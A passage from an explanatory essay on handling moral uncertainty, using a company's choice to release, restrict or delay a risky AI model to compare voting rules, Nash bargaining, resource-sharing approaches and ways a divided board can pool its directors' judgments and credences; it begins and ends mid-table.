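| Maximin | picks the option whose lowest score on any worldview is highest | Delay, if both theories score investor points alike and the lexical weight is above 7 |
| Approval voting | picks the option that most delegates find acceptable | depends on what they find acceptable |
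| Ranked choice voting | eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes until one has a majority | Release |
| Borda rule | awards points for position in each ranking | Release |
| Moral Marketplace | lets each worldview spend its own share of the budget | none, as there is no budget to divide |
| Nash bargaining | looks for deals that improve on the Marketplace result | needs a different starting point |

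The outcome of approval voting can depend heavily on details. By default, the tool's delegates approve of any option that gives them at least 80% of their highest possible score. The balancing delegates would approve of Release and Restrict, which would tie on 90 votes if the lexical delegates approved only of Delay. If the lexical delegates also approved of Restrict, it would win with all 100 votes. Adding 100 to every balancing score wouldn't change the theory, but it would lead the balancing delegates to approve of all three options. Delay would then win if the lexical delegates approved only of that option.

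Rethink Priorities found similar variation in a parliament based on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, who try to use their resources to do as much good as possible. My Favourite Theory favoured projects to prevent global catastrophes. MEC divided the money between AI projects and shrimp welfare, while ranked choice voting gave it all to shrimp welfare. Approval voting and bargaining spread it widely.

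The tool can't represent a lexical worldview exactly, because its scores are ordinary numbers. If a worldview gives investors any importance at all, their interests can outweigh a small enough risk to the public, which lexical priority rules out. Setting the importance of investors to zero would prevent this, but their interests could then no longer break ties between equally safe options.

The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives pleasure and pain no importance, so they can't break ties. A lexical theory could rank them below justice and still use them as tie-breakers. Approval voting can handle worldviews that only rank options, so a lexical delegate could vote without scoring them, but someone would have to decide which options the delegate approves of.

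Rethink Priorities warns that its format may not suit theories built around duties and prohibitions, whose delegates might behave differently in a parliament. The deals in the release example depend on lexical delegates being willing to vote for Restrict, an option they think endangers the public, if this lowers the total risk. Some people who believe safety takes priority might refuse to vote that way.

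## Bargaining with a delegate who will not trade safety for anything

The company's ten lexical delegates and ninety balancing delegates would all gain from a deal that gives Restrict between 13 and 74 votes. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, studies where negotiators will settle when several deals would benefit everyone, and some philosophers have applied it to moral uncertainty. Which deal it recommends here depends heavily on what happens if the delegates fail to agree and on which deals a lexical delegate would accept. A delegate who would never accept extra danger for money might still accept a small danger to avoid a larger one.

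### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash published the standard theory of bargaining in 1950. Each negotiator has a score for every possible deal and for the *disagreement point*, the outcome if they reach no deal. A negotiator's gain from a deal is its score minus the score of the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal with the largest product of gains. A deal that gives two people gains of 4 each (4 × 4 = 16) therefore beats one that gives them gains of 2 and 6 (2 × 6 = 12).

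Nash proved that this is the only rule with four properties, which Kaczmarek and colleagues find plausible:

- Rescaling a negotiator's scores doesn't change the result.
- No available deal is better for one negotiator without being worse for another.
- Negotiators in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing a deal that nobody would have chosen anyway makes no difference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the people with moral theories and use the agent's credences as exponents. For the company's two theories, the quantity to maximise is:

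Nash product of A = (L(A) − L(d))ᶜ × (B(A) − B(d))¹⁻ᶜ

L(A) and B(A) are option A's scores on the lexical and balancing theories, *d* is the disagreement point, and *c* is the credence in the lexical theory, here 0.1. The exponents give a proportional gain more weight on a theory with more credence. An option is eligible only if it scores at least as high as the disagreement point on both theories.

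The company doesn't need an exchange rate between the theories, because multiplying all the balancing scores by 100 multiplies every product by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The ranking also doesn't depend on how the company counts theories, though counting them was a serious problem for My Favourite Theory. If the company splits its credence in balancing among several identical copies of the theory, the exponents still add up to the same total.

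### A stand-in for the lexical theory

The formula needs the size of each gain, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. They call this "a little awkward" and don't know how to avoid it. The lexical theory violates the continuity axiom, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it. We can approximate the theory as before, with a balancing weight of 1,000.

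It is easier to compare the theories' scores if we set the worst option on each theory to 0 and the best to 1.

| Option | Lexical stand-in | Balancing theory |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1 |
| Restrict | 0.8 | 0.867 |
| Delay | 1 | 0 |

Restrict gets 0.8 from the lexical stand-in because it avoids four-fifths of the risk that Release carries. A weight of a million would give almost the same figure, but under MEC the choice of weight could determine which option is chosen.

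The stand-in is still only an approximation, but this doesn't affect the results below, because the options' risks are far enough apart.

### Starting from each side's worst result

One possible disagreement point gives each side its worst score from any available option. The lexical delegates get their score for Release, and the balancing delegates get theirs for Delay. No single option is this bad on both theories, so the disagreement point doesn't correspond to anything the company could do.

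Both baseline scores in the table are 0, so each side's gain equals its score. Release and Delay each leave one side with no gain, so their Nash products are zero. The product for Restrict is 0.8 to the power 0.1, multiplied by 0.867 to the power 0.9, or about 0.860, which makes it the best of the three options.

A lottery does slightly better. If the company has a 75% chance of restricting the model and a 25% chance of releasing it, the scores are 0.6 and 0.9 and the product is about 0.864, the highest possible. The average risk is 2 in 1,000.

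The lexical delegates get the whole benefit of cooperating here. If each side had instead taken its share of a lottery between Delay and Release, the balancing score would still have been 0.9, but the risk would have been higher, at 4.5 in 1,000.

When the credence in the lexical theory is below 13.3%, the chance of Restrict is 7.5 times that credence. A 10% credence therefore gives Restrict a 75% chance, and a one-in-a-billion credence would have almost no effect. Restrict is certain at credences from 13.3% to 80%. Above 80%, the best deal mixes Restrict with Delay.

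But the company may be unwilling to decide by lottery. If it considers only the three definite options, Restrict wins at any credence in lexical priority strictly between 0% and 100%, because the other two always have a product of zero. Even a company with one-in-a-billion credence in either theory would have to restrict its model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by including all lotteries among the options. The company could also work out the best lottery and then choose that lottery's most probable option without holding the draw. It would then restrict the model if its credence in lexical priority were between about 6.7% and a very high limit.

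### The lexical veto

When a trade union negotiates with an employer, the disagreement point may be a strike. The delegates here are imaginary, so no fact settles what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept this, and would choose whichever disagreement point makes bargaining theory's advice most satisfactory. They suggest several possibilities, including a lottery in which each moral theory's favourite option is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Greaves also uses this lottery as the disagreement point in her slides on the parliamentary model.

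At 10% credence in the lexical theory, the choice of disagreement point can lead to any of the three options:

| Disagreement point | Result of bargaining |
|---|---|
| Each side's worst score | 75% Restrict, 25% Release |
| Lottery: 10% Delay, 90% Release | 19% Restrict, 81% Release |
| Delay | Delay |
| Restrict | Restrict |
| Release | Release |

If the disagreement point is Delay, the lexical delegates already have their best possible result. Any other option would be worse for them, so they can veto it even if their credence is only one in a billion. If the disagreement point is Release, the balancing delegates have the veto and the lexical delegates get nothing.

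The company can't easily avoid this problem by choosing a natural default. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention two candidates, doing nothing and taking the option that is best on non-moral grounds. For a company with a finished model, doing nothing presumably means Delay, while the best option for its profits is probably Release. These two seemingly neutral defaults therefore give opposite results, and choosing either one decides the matter in favor of one side before the bargaining starts.

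Using each side's worst score as the disagreement point is more even-handed, but it can let an option that everybody rejects change the result. Suppose an employee points out that the company could publish the model online for free, with a risk of 50 in 1,000 and no benefit to investors. This is the worst option on both theories, so it becomes the new disagreement point. Compared with it, Release, Restrict and Delay are all large gains in safety, so the differences between them matter less, and the result is now Release with certainty.

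Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar case. Abdullah runs a grant programme and receives several serious applications, plus a proposal to study migraines by injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. That proposal is no better than the others on any view he takes seriously, so it shouldn't affect how he chooses among them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose leaving out such options when finding each side's worst score, which restores the original result for the company. Supporters of the equal-variance version of MEC can also leave them out when measuring how spread out a theory's scores are.

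### Delegates who refuse to endorse any danger

So far, the lexical delegates have judged deals by their total risk, which is why they accept Restrict to avoid a more dangerous lottery. Other people who put safety first might refuse to endorse any option that endangers the public, even to prevent something worse. They are closer to supporters of an absolute prohibition, and would see agreeing to Restrict as a breach of duty even though Release would be more dangerous.

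We could represent such a delegate by giving Release and Restrict a score of 0 and Delay a score of 1. The balancing delegates prefer Release to Restrict, and the lexical delegates are now indifferent between them, so nobody has a reason to propose Restrict. If bargaining starts from each side's worst score, the Nash solution is a 10% chance of Delay and a 90% chance of Release. The average risk is 4.5 in 1,000, compared with 2 in 1,000 when the lexical delegates were willing to compromise.

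Even this version assumes that the delegate will accept an agreement with a 90% chance of Release. A stricter delegate would accept only Delay, which the balancing delegates would reject if they could do better without a deal. The result would then be the disagreement point, and if that were a pair of worst scores that matched no actual option, the company would get no advice.

The company therefore needs to know which of these views it gives 10% credence. A duty to the public seems to be mainly about how much danger the public faces, and the uncompromising delegate leaves the public in more danger unless Delay is the default. Refusing to compromise may still be admirable in a person, and many people think doing harm is morally different from failing to stop someone else from doing it.

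### Making decisions separately or together

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most important example, Jenny has two unrelated decisions to make. She can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She has 50% credence in a utilitarian theory and 50% in common-sense morality.

The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours giving the money to prevent extinction. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. The scores for each combination are:

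| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as a single decision, the delegates can trade. The utilitarian side concedes on the killing, the common-sense side concedes on the money, and each gets nearly everything it wants. If she makes the two decisions separately, the delegates have nothing to trade. When bargaining starts from each side's worst score, the Nash solution is then to toss a coin for each decision. She could end up killing someone and giving the money to the homeless, which both theories rank below the compromise.

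The company in the release example also has two decisions to make: whether to sell the model to vetted customers, and whether to sell it to everyone else.

| Decision | Extra risk | Investor points | Balancing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to vetted customers | 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Sell to everyone else | 4 in 1,000 | 3 | 1 |

Saying yes to both amounts to Release, and saying yes only to the first amounts to Restrict. If the delegates bargain over each decision separately, starting from each side's worst score, they agree both times on a 90% chance of selling. Together, the two decisions have an average risk of 4.5 in 1,000.

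If they bargain over both at once, the lexical delegates can stop opposing sales to vetted customers, which matter a lot to the balancing side and add relatively little risk. In return, the balancing delegates accept a drop in the chance of selling to everyone else, from 90% to 25%. This is the earlier deal of 75% Restrict and 25% Release. The balancing score is 6.75 either way, but the risk is now 2 in 1,000.

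The uncompromising delegate can't make this trade, because approving the sales to vetted customers would mean endorsing a danger. Bundling decisions helps only lexical delegates who will accept a smaller risk to avoid a larger one.

The difficulty is deciding what belongs in the bundle. The company could add next year's models, its security budget, or every decision it will ever make, and each addition could change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Considering everything at once would be least arbitrary, but nobody could do it, and they see no principled reason to choose any particular smaller bundle.

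MEC doesn't have this problem when the decisions are independent according to every theory. If the company averages the weights of the lexical stand-in and the balancing theory, it should sell to vetted customers when the averaged weight is below 7, and to everyone else when it is below 0.75. These are the same cut-offs as when it compared Release, Restrict and Delay together. But Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that the version of MEC that equalises the spread of each theory's scores has its own small-worlds problem.

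They also propose choosing the bundle by a rule they call *decisionism*, on which an agent's options are the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both of her questions at once, so she should consider them together. No one has to bargain over a complete plan for the rest of their life, because no one can decide on one. The company could certainly settle its sales to both groups of customers at once. Decisionism is a sensible rule, but it makes the right choice depend partly on how far ahead an agent can plan. Two companies with the same model and the same moral beliefs might have to act differently because one planned in more detail.

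### When bargaining is fanatical

Raising the stakes for one theory can't by itself let that theory decide the outcome of a Nash bargain, because rescaling a theory's scores doesn't change the outcome. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with a very low credence can still decide the outcome if the disagreement point is bad enough for the other side.

Suppose Restrict is unavailable, so the company has to choose Release, Delay or a lottery between them. Their condition for the Nash solution to be Delay with certainty is:

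*c* / (1 − *c*) > [(B(Release) − B(Delay)) / (B(Delay) − B(d))] × [(L(Delay) − L(d)) / (L(Delay) − L(Release))]

The first fraction on the right compares what the balancing side loses by accepting Delay with how much worse the disagreement point would be for it. If failing to agree would be catastrophic for that side, the fraction is close to zero and even a small *c* can satisfy the condition.

Suppose that without a deal the model would leak and the company would collapse, and that this outcome is exactly as dangerous as Release, so the second fraction is 1. At 10% credence in the lexical theory, Delay wins if the collapse is more than 67.5 balancing points worse than Delay. At a credence of one in a million, the collapse would have to be about 7.5 million points worse. The balancing delegates accept Delay, even though they hold nearly all the credence, because they would lose so much if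 the talks failed.

So bargaining can be fanatical, but only with certain disagreement points. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't sure whether those points would arise in the real cases people worry about, or whether fanaticism is a fault. They conclude that the Nash approach is somewhat less prone to fanaticism than MEC.

A tiny credence in a theory on which all options are equally good causes more trouble. Greaves points out that with any such credence, the method recommends almost nothing. No deal can produce a gain on that theory, so every Nash product is zero. If the company gave a one-in-a-million credence to the view that nothing matters morally, the formula could no longer rank the eligible options. MEC handles this case easily, because such a theory adds the same amount to every option's average.

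### Why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leaned towards MEC

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC. Their two reasons were the problem of small worlds and the way the Nash approach treats risk.

Maximising the Nash product is equivalent to maximising the average of the logarithms of the gains, weighted by credence. Logarithms rise more and more slowly, so an extra unit counts for less when a theory's gain is already large. Maximising the product therefore favours options that do reasonably well on every theory. This can look like an advantage, because many people who are unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more want to divide their donations between the two. MEC seldom recommends doing so unless extra donations to the same cause bring diminishing returns.

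The Nash formula averages each theory's score over all possible outcomes before taking the logarithm. So if each theory's score rises in proportion to the amount given, splitting a donation equally between two causes counts as no better than tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting their donations would be equally happy with the coin.

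The same is true of the company's lottery. Instead of releasing the model with a probability of 25%, the company could sell to all the vetted customers and a quarter of the rest. If risk and investor points rise in proportion to the number of customers, this plan has a risk of 2 in 1,000 and scores 6.75 on the balancing theory, the same as the lottery. The Nash formula therefore gives no reason to choose the plan over the lottery, although a company that wanted a compromise would surely prefer the plan to a random draw that might put the model on general sale.

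The revised version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is more favourable to bargaining. They now consider it an open question whether the Nash approach is better or worse than a version of MEC that puts theories on a common scale by comparing the structure of their scores.

### Giving each theory a share of the resources

Kaczmarek and colleagues develop an idea from Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). On their approach, each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in the theory. If the representatives make no deal, each spends its own share as it likes. This gives a disagreement point that isn't chosen simply for its results.

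The bargaining approach is partly an attempt to explain why it seems right to divide donations. Suppose Jane can't decide between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. The theories' representatives have nothing to trade, so Jane gives each cause a share of her money that matches her credence in the theory that favours it.

Trade helps in another of their examples. Jane has equal credence in a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anybody is bad. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other would fund contraception, and the two donations would cancel out. Giving all the money to a fertility project is worth 10 points on the first theory and −10 on the second, while giving it all to a contraception project is worth −10 on the first and 10 on the second. Giving it all to mosquito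 nets is worth 3 points on both. Without a deal, both sides get zero, so the Nash solution is to spend everything on nets.

The company could divide a safety budget this way, giving the lexical theory a tenth, but it can't divide an all-or-nothing choice. For those choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that theory. The representatives can agree beforehand what the winner will do.

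In their example, floods threaten ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. The agent gives equal credence to two theories, one on which a canary's life is worth as much as a giraffe's and one on which it is worth a quarter as much. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. Choosing a shaft by an even draw has an expected value of 15 giraffe lives on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so the representatives agree to block neither, whoever wins.

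The company's representatives can't reach such a neat agreement at 10% credence in the lexical theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the ordinary Nash formula, without exponents, because the tickets already reflect the credences. This gives Restrict a 44% chance and Release a 56% chance. Greaves uses both exponents and a lottery, which counts the credences twice, so Restrict had only a 19% chance in the earlier table.

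If the company took the option most likely to win instead of holding the draw, it would release the model. If its credence in the lexical theory were slightly higher, above about 11.4%, it would restrict the model.

### Lloyd's property rights

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* also gives each theory a share of the agent's resources, but replaces the Nash formula with a rule that doesn't need utilities. The lexical theory can therefore take part without having its priorities represented by numbers.

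The rule, called Position Maximin, applies only to deals that both sides accept and that can't be improved for one side without harming the other. Each side scores a deal by the fraction of these deals it considers no better than that one, and the rule selects the deal whose lower score is highest. In the release example, the acceptable deals range from a 12.5% to a 75% chance of Restrict. The lexical side wants the highest chance and the balancing side wants the lowest, so the rule selects the midpoint, about 44%. This matches the ordinary Nash solution, although Lloyd's rule uses only each side's ranking of the deals.

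The approach still requires a way to measure fractions of a continuous range. Lloyd assumes that every resource has a privileged scale, such as hours rather than hours squared for working time. Probability is an obvious scale for the company's lottery, but other bargains may not have an obvious scale.

Lloyd also objects that the Nash formula penalises caution. In Lloyd's example, a theory with 60% credence prefers a guaranteed donation to a gamble that would give the same amount on average. Its representative is so keen to avoid ending up with nothing that it settles for half the money. A theory shouldn't lose influence over a charity budget just because it is averse to risk.

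For all-or-nothing choices, Lloyd uses a lottery like that of Kaczmarek and colleagues and lets the representatives trade their chances. Each indivisible unit of a resource gets a separate draw. As the number of units grows, each theory controls roughly its proportional share, and the result approaches an ordinary division of resources.

Lloyd also lets the representatives trade influence over one decision for influence over a later one, so nobody has to bundle every decision together by hand. In one example, two equally credible theories each score 750 if their representatives spend their own money at two different times. If each representative instead controls the spending that matters most to its theory, both theories score 1,100.

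But credences can change between the two decisions. Lloyd thinks an agent shouldn't be bound by theories it has stopped believing, and works out each new decision as if the agent had always had its present credences. Suppose the lexical side accepts some danger this year in return for more caution next year. If the company's credence in the lexical theory then falls, the company owes less caution. This respects its current beliefs, but the public would already have been exposed to this year's danger.

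Both approaches limit fanaticism by giving a theory a weaker bargaining position when its credence is lower. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is almost certain that a religious charity does no good, but accepts that saving a soul would be astronomically valuable if the religion were true. MEC may require the donor to give the charity everything. Under their approach, the religion's representative controls only a tiny share of the money, however valuable a soul would be. A company with one-in-a-billion credence in lexical priority would likewise have only about a four-in-a-billion chance of choosing Restrict.

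The drawback is that a real difference in stakes between theories has no effect either. Lloyd considers an agent who moves credence from one theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much, and the bargain doesn't change. Lloyd's preferred reply is that nobody can meaningfully compare stakes across theories, so the supposed hundredfold difference doesn't exist. If endangering the public is wrong on one theory and disappointing investors is wrong on another, a company that accepts this reply can't also say that the first wrong would be worse.

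## When the uncertain agent is a company with a divided board

So far the company has had a single 10% credence in the lexical theory, as if it were one person. In practice a board of directors would decide, and its members might disagree about ethics, the facts, or both. The board then needs a method for combining their opinions into one decision, and the choice of method can matter as much as the choice between MEC and a moral parliament.

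### Can a company have moral beliefs?

In *Group agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above the people in them. On their account, an agent is anything that has goals and beliefs about its surroundings, and can act on those beliefs to pursue those goals. A company can meet these conditions if it has an orderly way of making decisions, such as majority voting, whose results count as the company's beliefs.

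A group sometimes has to adopt a view that most of its members reject. *Group agency and supervenience* argues that if a group is to be rational, its judgment on a question can't in general depend only on what its members think about that question.

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) accepts that groups sometimes adopt views most members reject, but denies that there is a group mind. Individuals decide which questions to put to a vote, and they can vote insincerely to get the result they want. On this view, only the directors and other people involved in a company have beliefs, though it can still be useful to talk about what the company believes, just as scholars of international relations find it useful to talk about what a country wants.

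List and Pettit's argument, even if correct, doesn't give the company a *credence*, because it concerns yes-or-no judgments, and they deliberately set degrees of belief aside. A board that wants to say "we are 10% confident that safety has lexical priority" needs a rule for getting that number from its members. It needs the rule even if Moen is right that the number is only shorthand for the rule's result.

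### A board that accepts the reasons and rejects the conclusion

Suppose the directors are Ada, Ben and Cleo. They agree to block the release if public safety has lexical priority *and* the release would endanger the public, and otherwise to allow it. (All three think that if the duties should be balanced, the commitments to investors are large enough to justify this release.) They vote as follows:

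| | Does safety have lexical priority? | Would this release endanger the public? | Should the board block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent. Ben puts safety first but thinks the model is safe, while Cleo thinks it is dangerous but worth selling. The majority's answers contradict each other, because the board agreed that safety comes first and that the model is dangerous, but declined to block the release.

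Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority can accept each point even though only one judge accepts both. List and Pettit call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*.

The board could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two premises and accepting whatever follows, in which case it would block the release. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and allow the release by two votes to one.

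Voting on the conclusion is quicker, and no majority has to carry out a decision it opposes. Voting on the premises may be better at producing decisions based on sound reasons, as Moen notes. It also gives the company reasons it can publish and be held to. This matters because a board seldom answers all its questions on the same day. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A board could likewise resolve in January that safety comes first, accept a worrying test report in June, and vote to release the model in September, with a majority each time.

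But voting on the premises is easy to manipulate. Ben wants the model released and can see that honest votes on the premises will block it. If he falsely votes that safety doesn't have lexical priority, that premise fails and the model is released. Cleo could get the same result by voting that the model is safe. Moen argues that such opportunities almost always exist, and that individuals therefore remain in control of what a group "believes". A chair who knows how everyone will vote can also choose the outcome by deciding which questions to ask.

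The board could even treat its decision not to block the release as settled and give up one of the premises instead. List and Pettit point out that this is another way for a group to become consistent. There are then three pairs of questions that the board could vote on:

| Questions put to the vote | Majority answers | What the board must then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Does safety come first? Is the release dangerous? | yes, yes | block the release |
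| Does safety come first? Should we block the release? | yes, no | the release isn't dangerous |
| Is the release dangerous? Should we block it? | yes, no | safety doesn't come first |

In the second row, the board puts safety first and wants to sell its model, so it concludes that the model is safe. That is a bad way to answer a factual question, and a good reason to use tests to determine separately whether the model is dangerous. The reasoning in the third row is more respectable, because people do sometimes give up a moral principle when they can't accept what it implies in a particular case.

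### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

The trouble isn't specific to majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining yes-or-no judgments on connected questions like these can do all of the following:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any set of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which opinions.
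- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to each question depends only on members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- **Collective rationality:** the group answers every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from its answers.

A board therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. If it votes on the premises, it gives up systematicity, because it decides some questions by the directors' votes and deduces the answers to the rest.

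The board could also narrow the range of opinions through discussion. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of directors can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. Ada, Ben and Cleo can't do this. Each disagrees with the other two on one question, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, and there are only two ends. But if further testing convinced Cleo that the model was safe, they could stand in the order Ada, Ben, Cleo. The majority would then agree with Ben, who is in the middle, on all three questions: safety comes first, the model isn't dangerous, and the board shouldn't block it. The directors can therefore escape the dilemma without agreeing about ethics.

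Giving up anonymity means letting somebody have the final say. List and Pettit observe that companies already do this, since shareholders rely on directors to keep the company's views consistent and can revolt if the directors do it badly. This solves the problem for shareholders, but the problem returns when the directors disagree. The board could then give the final say to its chair, or to a safety committee like OpenAI's, which the next section describes.

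The board's remaining option is to leave some questions unanswered. With three connected questions, it never contradicts itself if it adopts only answers that more than two-thirds of directors support. Suppose more than two-thirds accepted each premise and more than two-thirds opposed blocking the release. Fewer than a third would dissent from each answer, so at least one director would have to hold all three, which is inconsistent. The rule requires seven votes on a board of nine and unanimity on a board of three, so Ada, Ben and Cleo would have no collective view on any of the questions. Whether the model went on sale would then depend on what happens when the board fails to decide, much as the disagreement point can determine the outcome of a bargain.

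### Pooling the directors' credences

Directors seldom feel certain enough for a plain yes or no, so it can help to let them state probabilities. *Linear pooling* averages those probabilities. In an example from *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025), someone who thinks a claim is 40% likely reads a columnist who thinks it is 80% likely, and moves to 60%.

Averaging removes the contradiction in the earlier vote. If we treat each yes as 100% and each no as 0%, the board has a credence of two-thirds in each premise and one-third in both together. Those figures are compatible, because each premise can be likely without both being likely together. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* compares what happens when a rule must treat each question separately and preserve any consensus among the members. These requirements lead to linear pooling for probabilities, but to dictatorship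 for yes-or-no judgments, meaning that the group always copies one member.

Dietrich and List also developed a premise-based version of pooling, in which the group's probabilities for its basic questions constrain its probabilities for the others. If Ada, Ben and Cleo pooled only their views on the premises and treated the premises as independent, their credence that the board should block the release would be two-thirds times two-thirds, or about 44%, rather than 33%. So the choice between pooling premises and pooling conclusions still affects the result, but less drastically.

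#### One director's doubt

Now suppose that on a different board, two directors have no credence in the lexical theory and the third has 30%. Their average credence is 10%, the figure used in the release example. If the lexical theory's stakes are infinite, MEC recommends Delay, because any positive credence in that theory outweighs the other theories. The third director's credence therefore determines the decision, even though the other two are certain that the theory is false.

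The directors could instead apply MEC separately and then vote. The two who are certain of the balancing theory would choose Release and the third would choose Delay, so the company would release the model. The outcome again depends on whether the board combines its members' reasons or their conclusions.

A moral parliament applies linear pooling almost automatically. If each director appoints 100 delegates, 30 of the 300, or a tenth, will represent the lexical theory, so the lone doubter has some influence but can't dictate the decision.

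#### One director's certainty

*Geometric pooling* multiplies the credences instead of adding them. For each theory, a board of three takes the cube root of the product of its members' credences, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If even one director gives a theory a credence of zero, the board's credence in it is also zero, however likely the other directors think it is. The board with credences of 0%, 0% and 30% in the lexical theory therefore ends up with a credence of zero.

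| Directors' credences in the lexical theory | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 0%, 30%, 30% | 20% | 0% |
| one in a million, one in a million, 30% | 10% | 0.0075% |
| 1%, 1%, 30% | 10.7% | 3.4% |
| 0%, 30%, 100% | 43.3% | no answer |

In the last row, one director is certain that the lexical theory is false and another is certain that it is true. Both products are therefore zero and cannot be rescaled.

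The first and third rows differ by only a millionth in two directors' opinions. But if the lexical theory has infinite stakes, MEC with geometric pooling recommends Release in the first row and Delay in the third. With finite stakes, the pooling methods differ less, but the choice between them can still change the recommendation. In the fourth row, both methods lead to Delay if a weight of 1,000 stands in for the lexical theory. With a weight of 100, linear pooling leads to Delay and geometric pooling to Restrict.

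Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that linear pooling may be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting closer to the truth, whereas geometric pooling can sometimes be justified on the second ground. One reason is that the result of linear pooling can depend on whether the directors respond to new evidence before or after they pool their credences. Suppose the directors at 0%, 0% and 30% hear an argument that they all think doubles the odds of the lexical theory. They get 15.4% if they revise their credences and then average them, but 18.2% if they average first. With geometric pooling, the order makes no difference whenever the method gives an answer.

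That suggests pooling opinions on the two premises differently. The question of how dangerous the model is has a true answer that tests can help to find, so the board should combine opinions in whatever way best uses the evidence, which may mean deferring to its testers. For the moral premise, it is less clear whether the board is looking for the truth or giving each director a fair say. A director who thinks the board is doing both has no obvious reason to prefer either formula.

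The board might also decline to settle on one number. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys methods that use imprecise probabilities, as well as linear and geometric pooling. The first board in the table could say that its credence lies somewhere in the range from 0% to 30%. With infinite stakes, Release is best at 0% and Delay is best at anything higher. Levi's rule permits any option that is best at some credence in the range, so it would permit both. The range would accurately reflect the directors' disagreement, but they would still have to choose between Release and Delay.

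### Overriding a unanimous board

Some voting procedures can override even a unanimous board. List and Pettit describe three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if, and only if, the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they could all bear the loss of pay. Each employee thinks a different one of these conditions fails, so all three oppose the purchase. But if they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two to one, and they must buy the guard.

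Averaging can do the same when directors disagree about both facts and values. Suppose a board must choose between Release and Delay. One director thinks Release has a risk of 10 in 1,000 and subtracts half a balancing point for each 1 in 1,000. The other two think the risk is 1 in 1,000 but subtract 5 points for it.

| | Risk of Release | Balancing weight | Score for Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | 10 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
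| Second director | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Third director | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Board's averages | 4 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 10 − 14 = −4 |

Delay scores 0, so every director favours Release. But a board that averages the risks and the weights separately must choose Delay.

The directors' unanimity is weak evidence that releasing the model is right, even though it seems outrageous for a board to do what none of its members wants. They agree only because each makes what the others would call a mistake. The first director's colleagues think this director cares far too little about mass casualties, and the first director thinks they badly underestimate the danger. If the first director is right about the danger and the others are right about how much mass casualties matter, Release scores 10 − 50 = −40. A board that discovers this kind of unanimity should talk further before voting.

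#### When every theory agrees

Under the *weak Pareto principle*, if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking must too. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, show that MEC can violate this principle if an agent adjusts its credences separately for each option. They treat a credence as the share of a group that favours a theory, so the result could apply to a board whose directors each support a different theory.

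In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either a stock of insulin or an unconscious patient. The country is under blockade, so losing the insulin might kill many people later. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, starts with 60% credence. A two-level theory, which follows moral rules where it has them and otherwise considers consequences, starts with 40%. Both theories favor saving the insulin.

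The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the credence of any theory that relies on predictions. For the insulin, both theories rely on predictions, so their credences stay in the same proportion. For the patient, the two-level theory relies instead on a simple rule about saving lives, so its credence rises to 87%.

| Option | Act utilitarianism | Two-level theory | Average with the original credences | Average with the adjusted credences |
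|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the insulin | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
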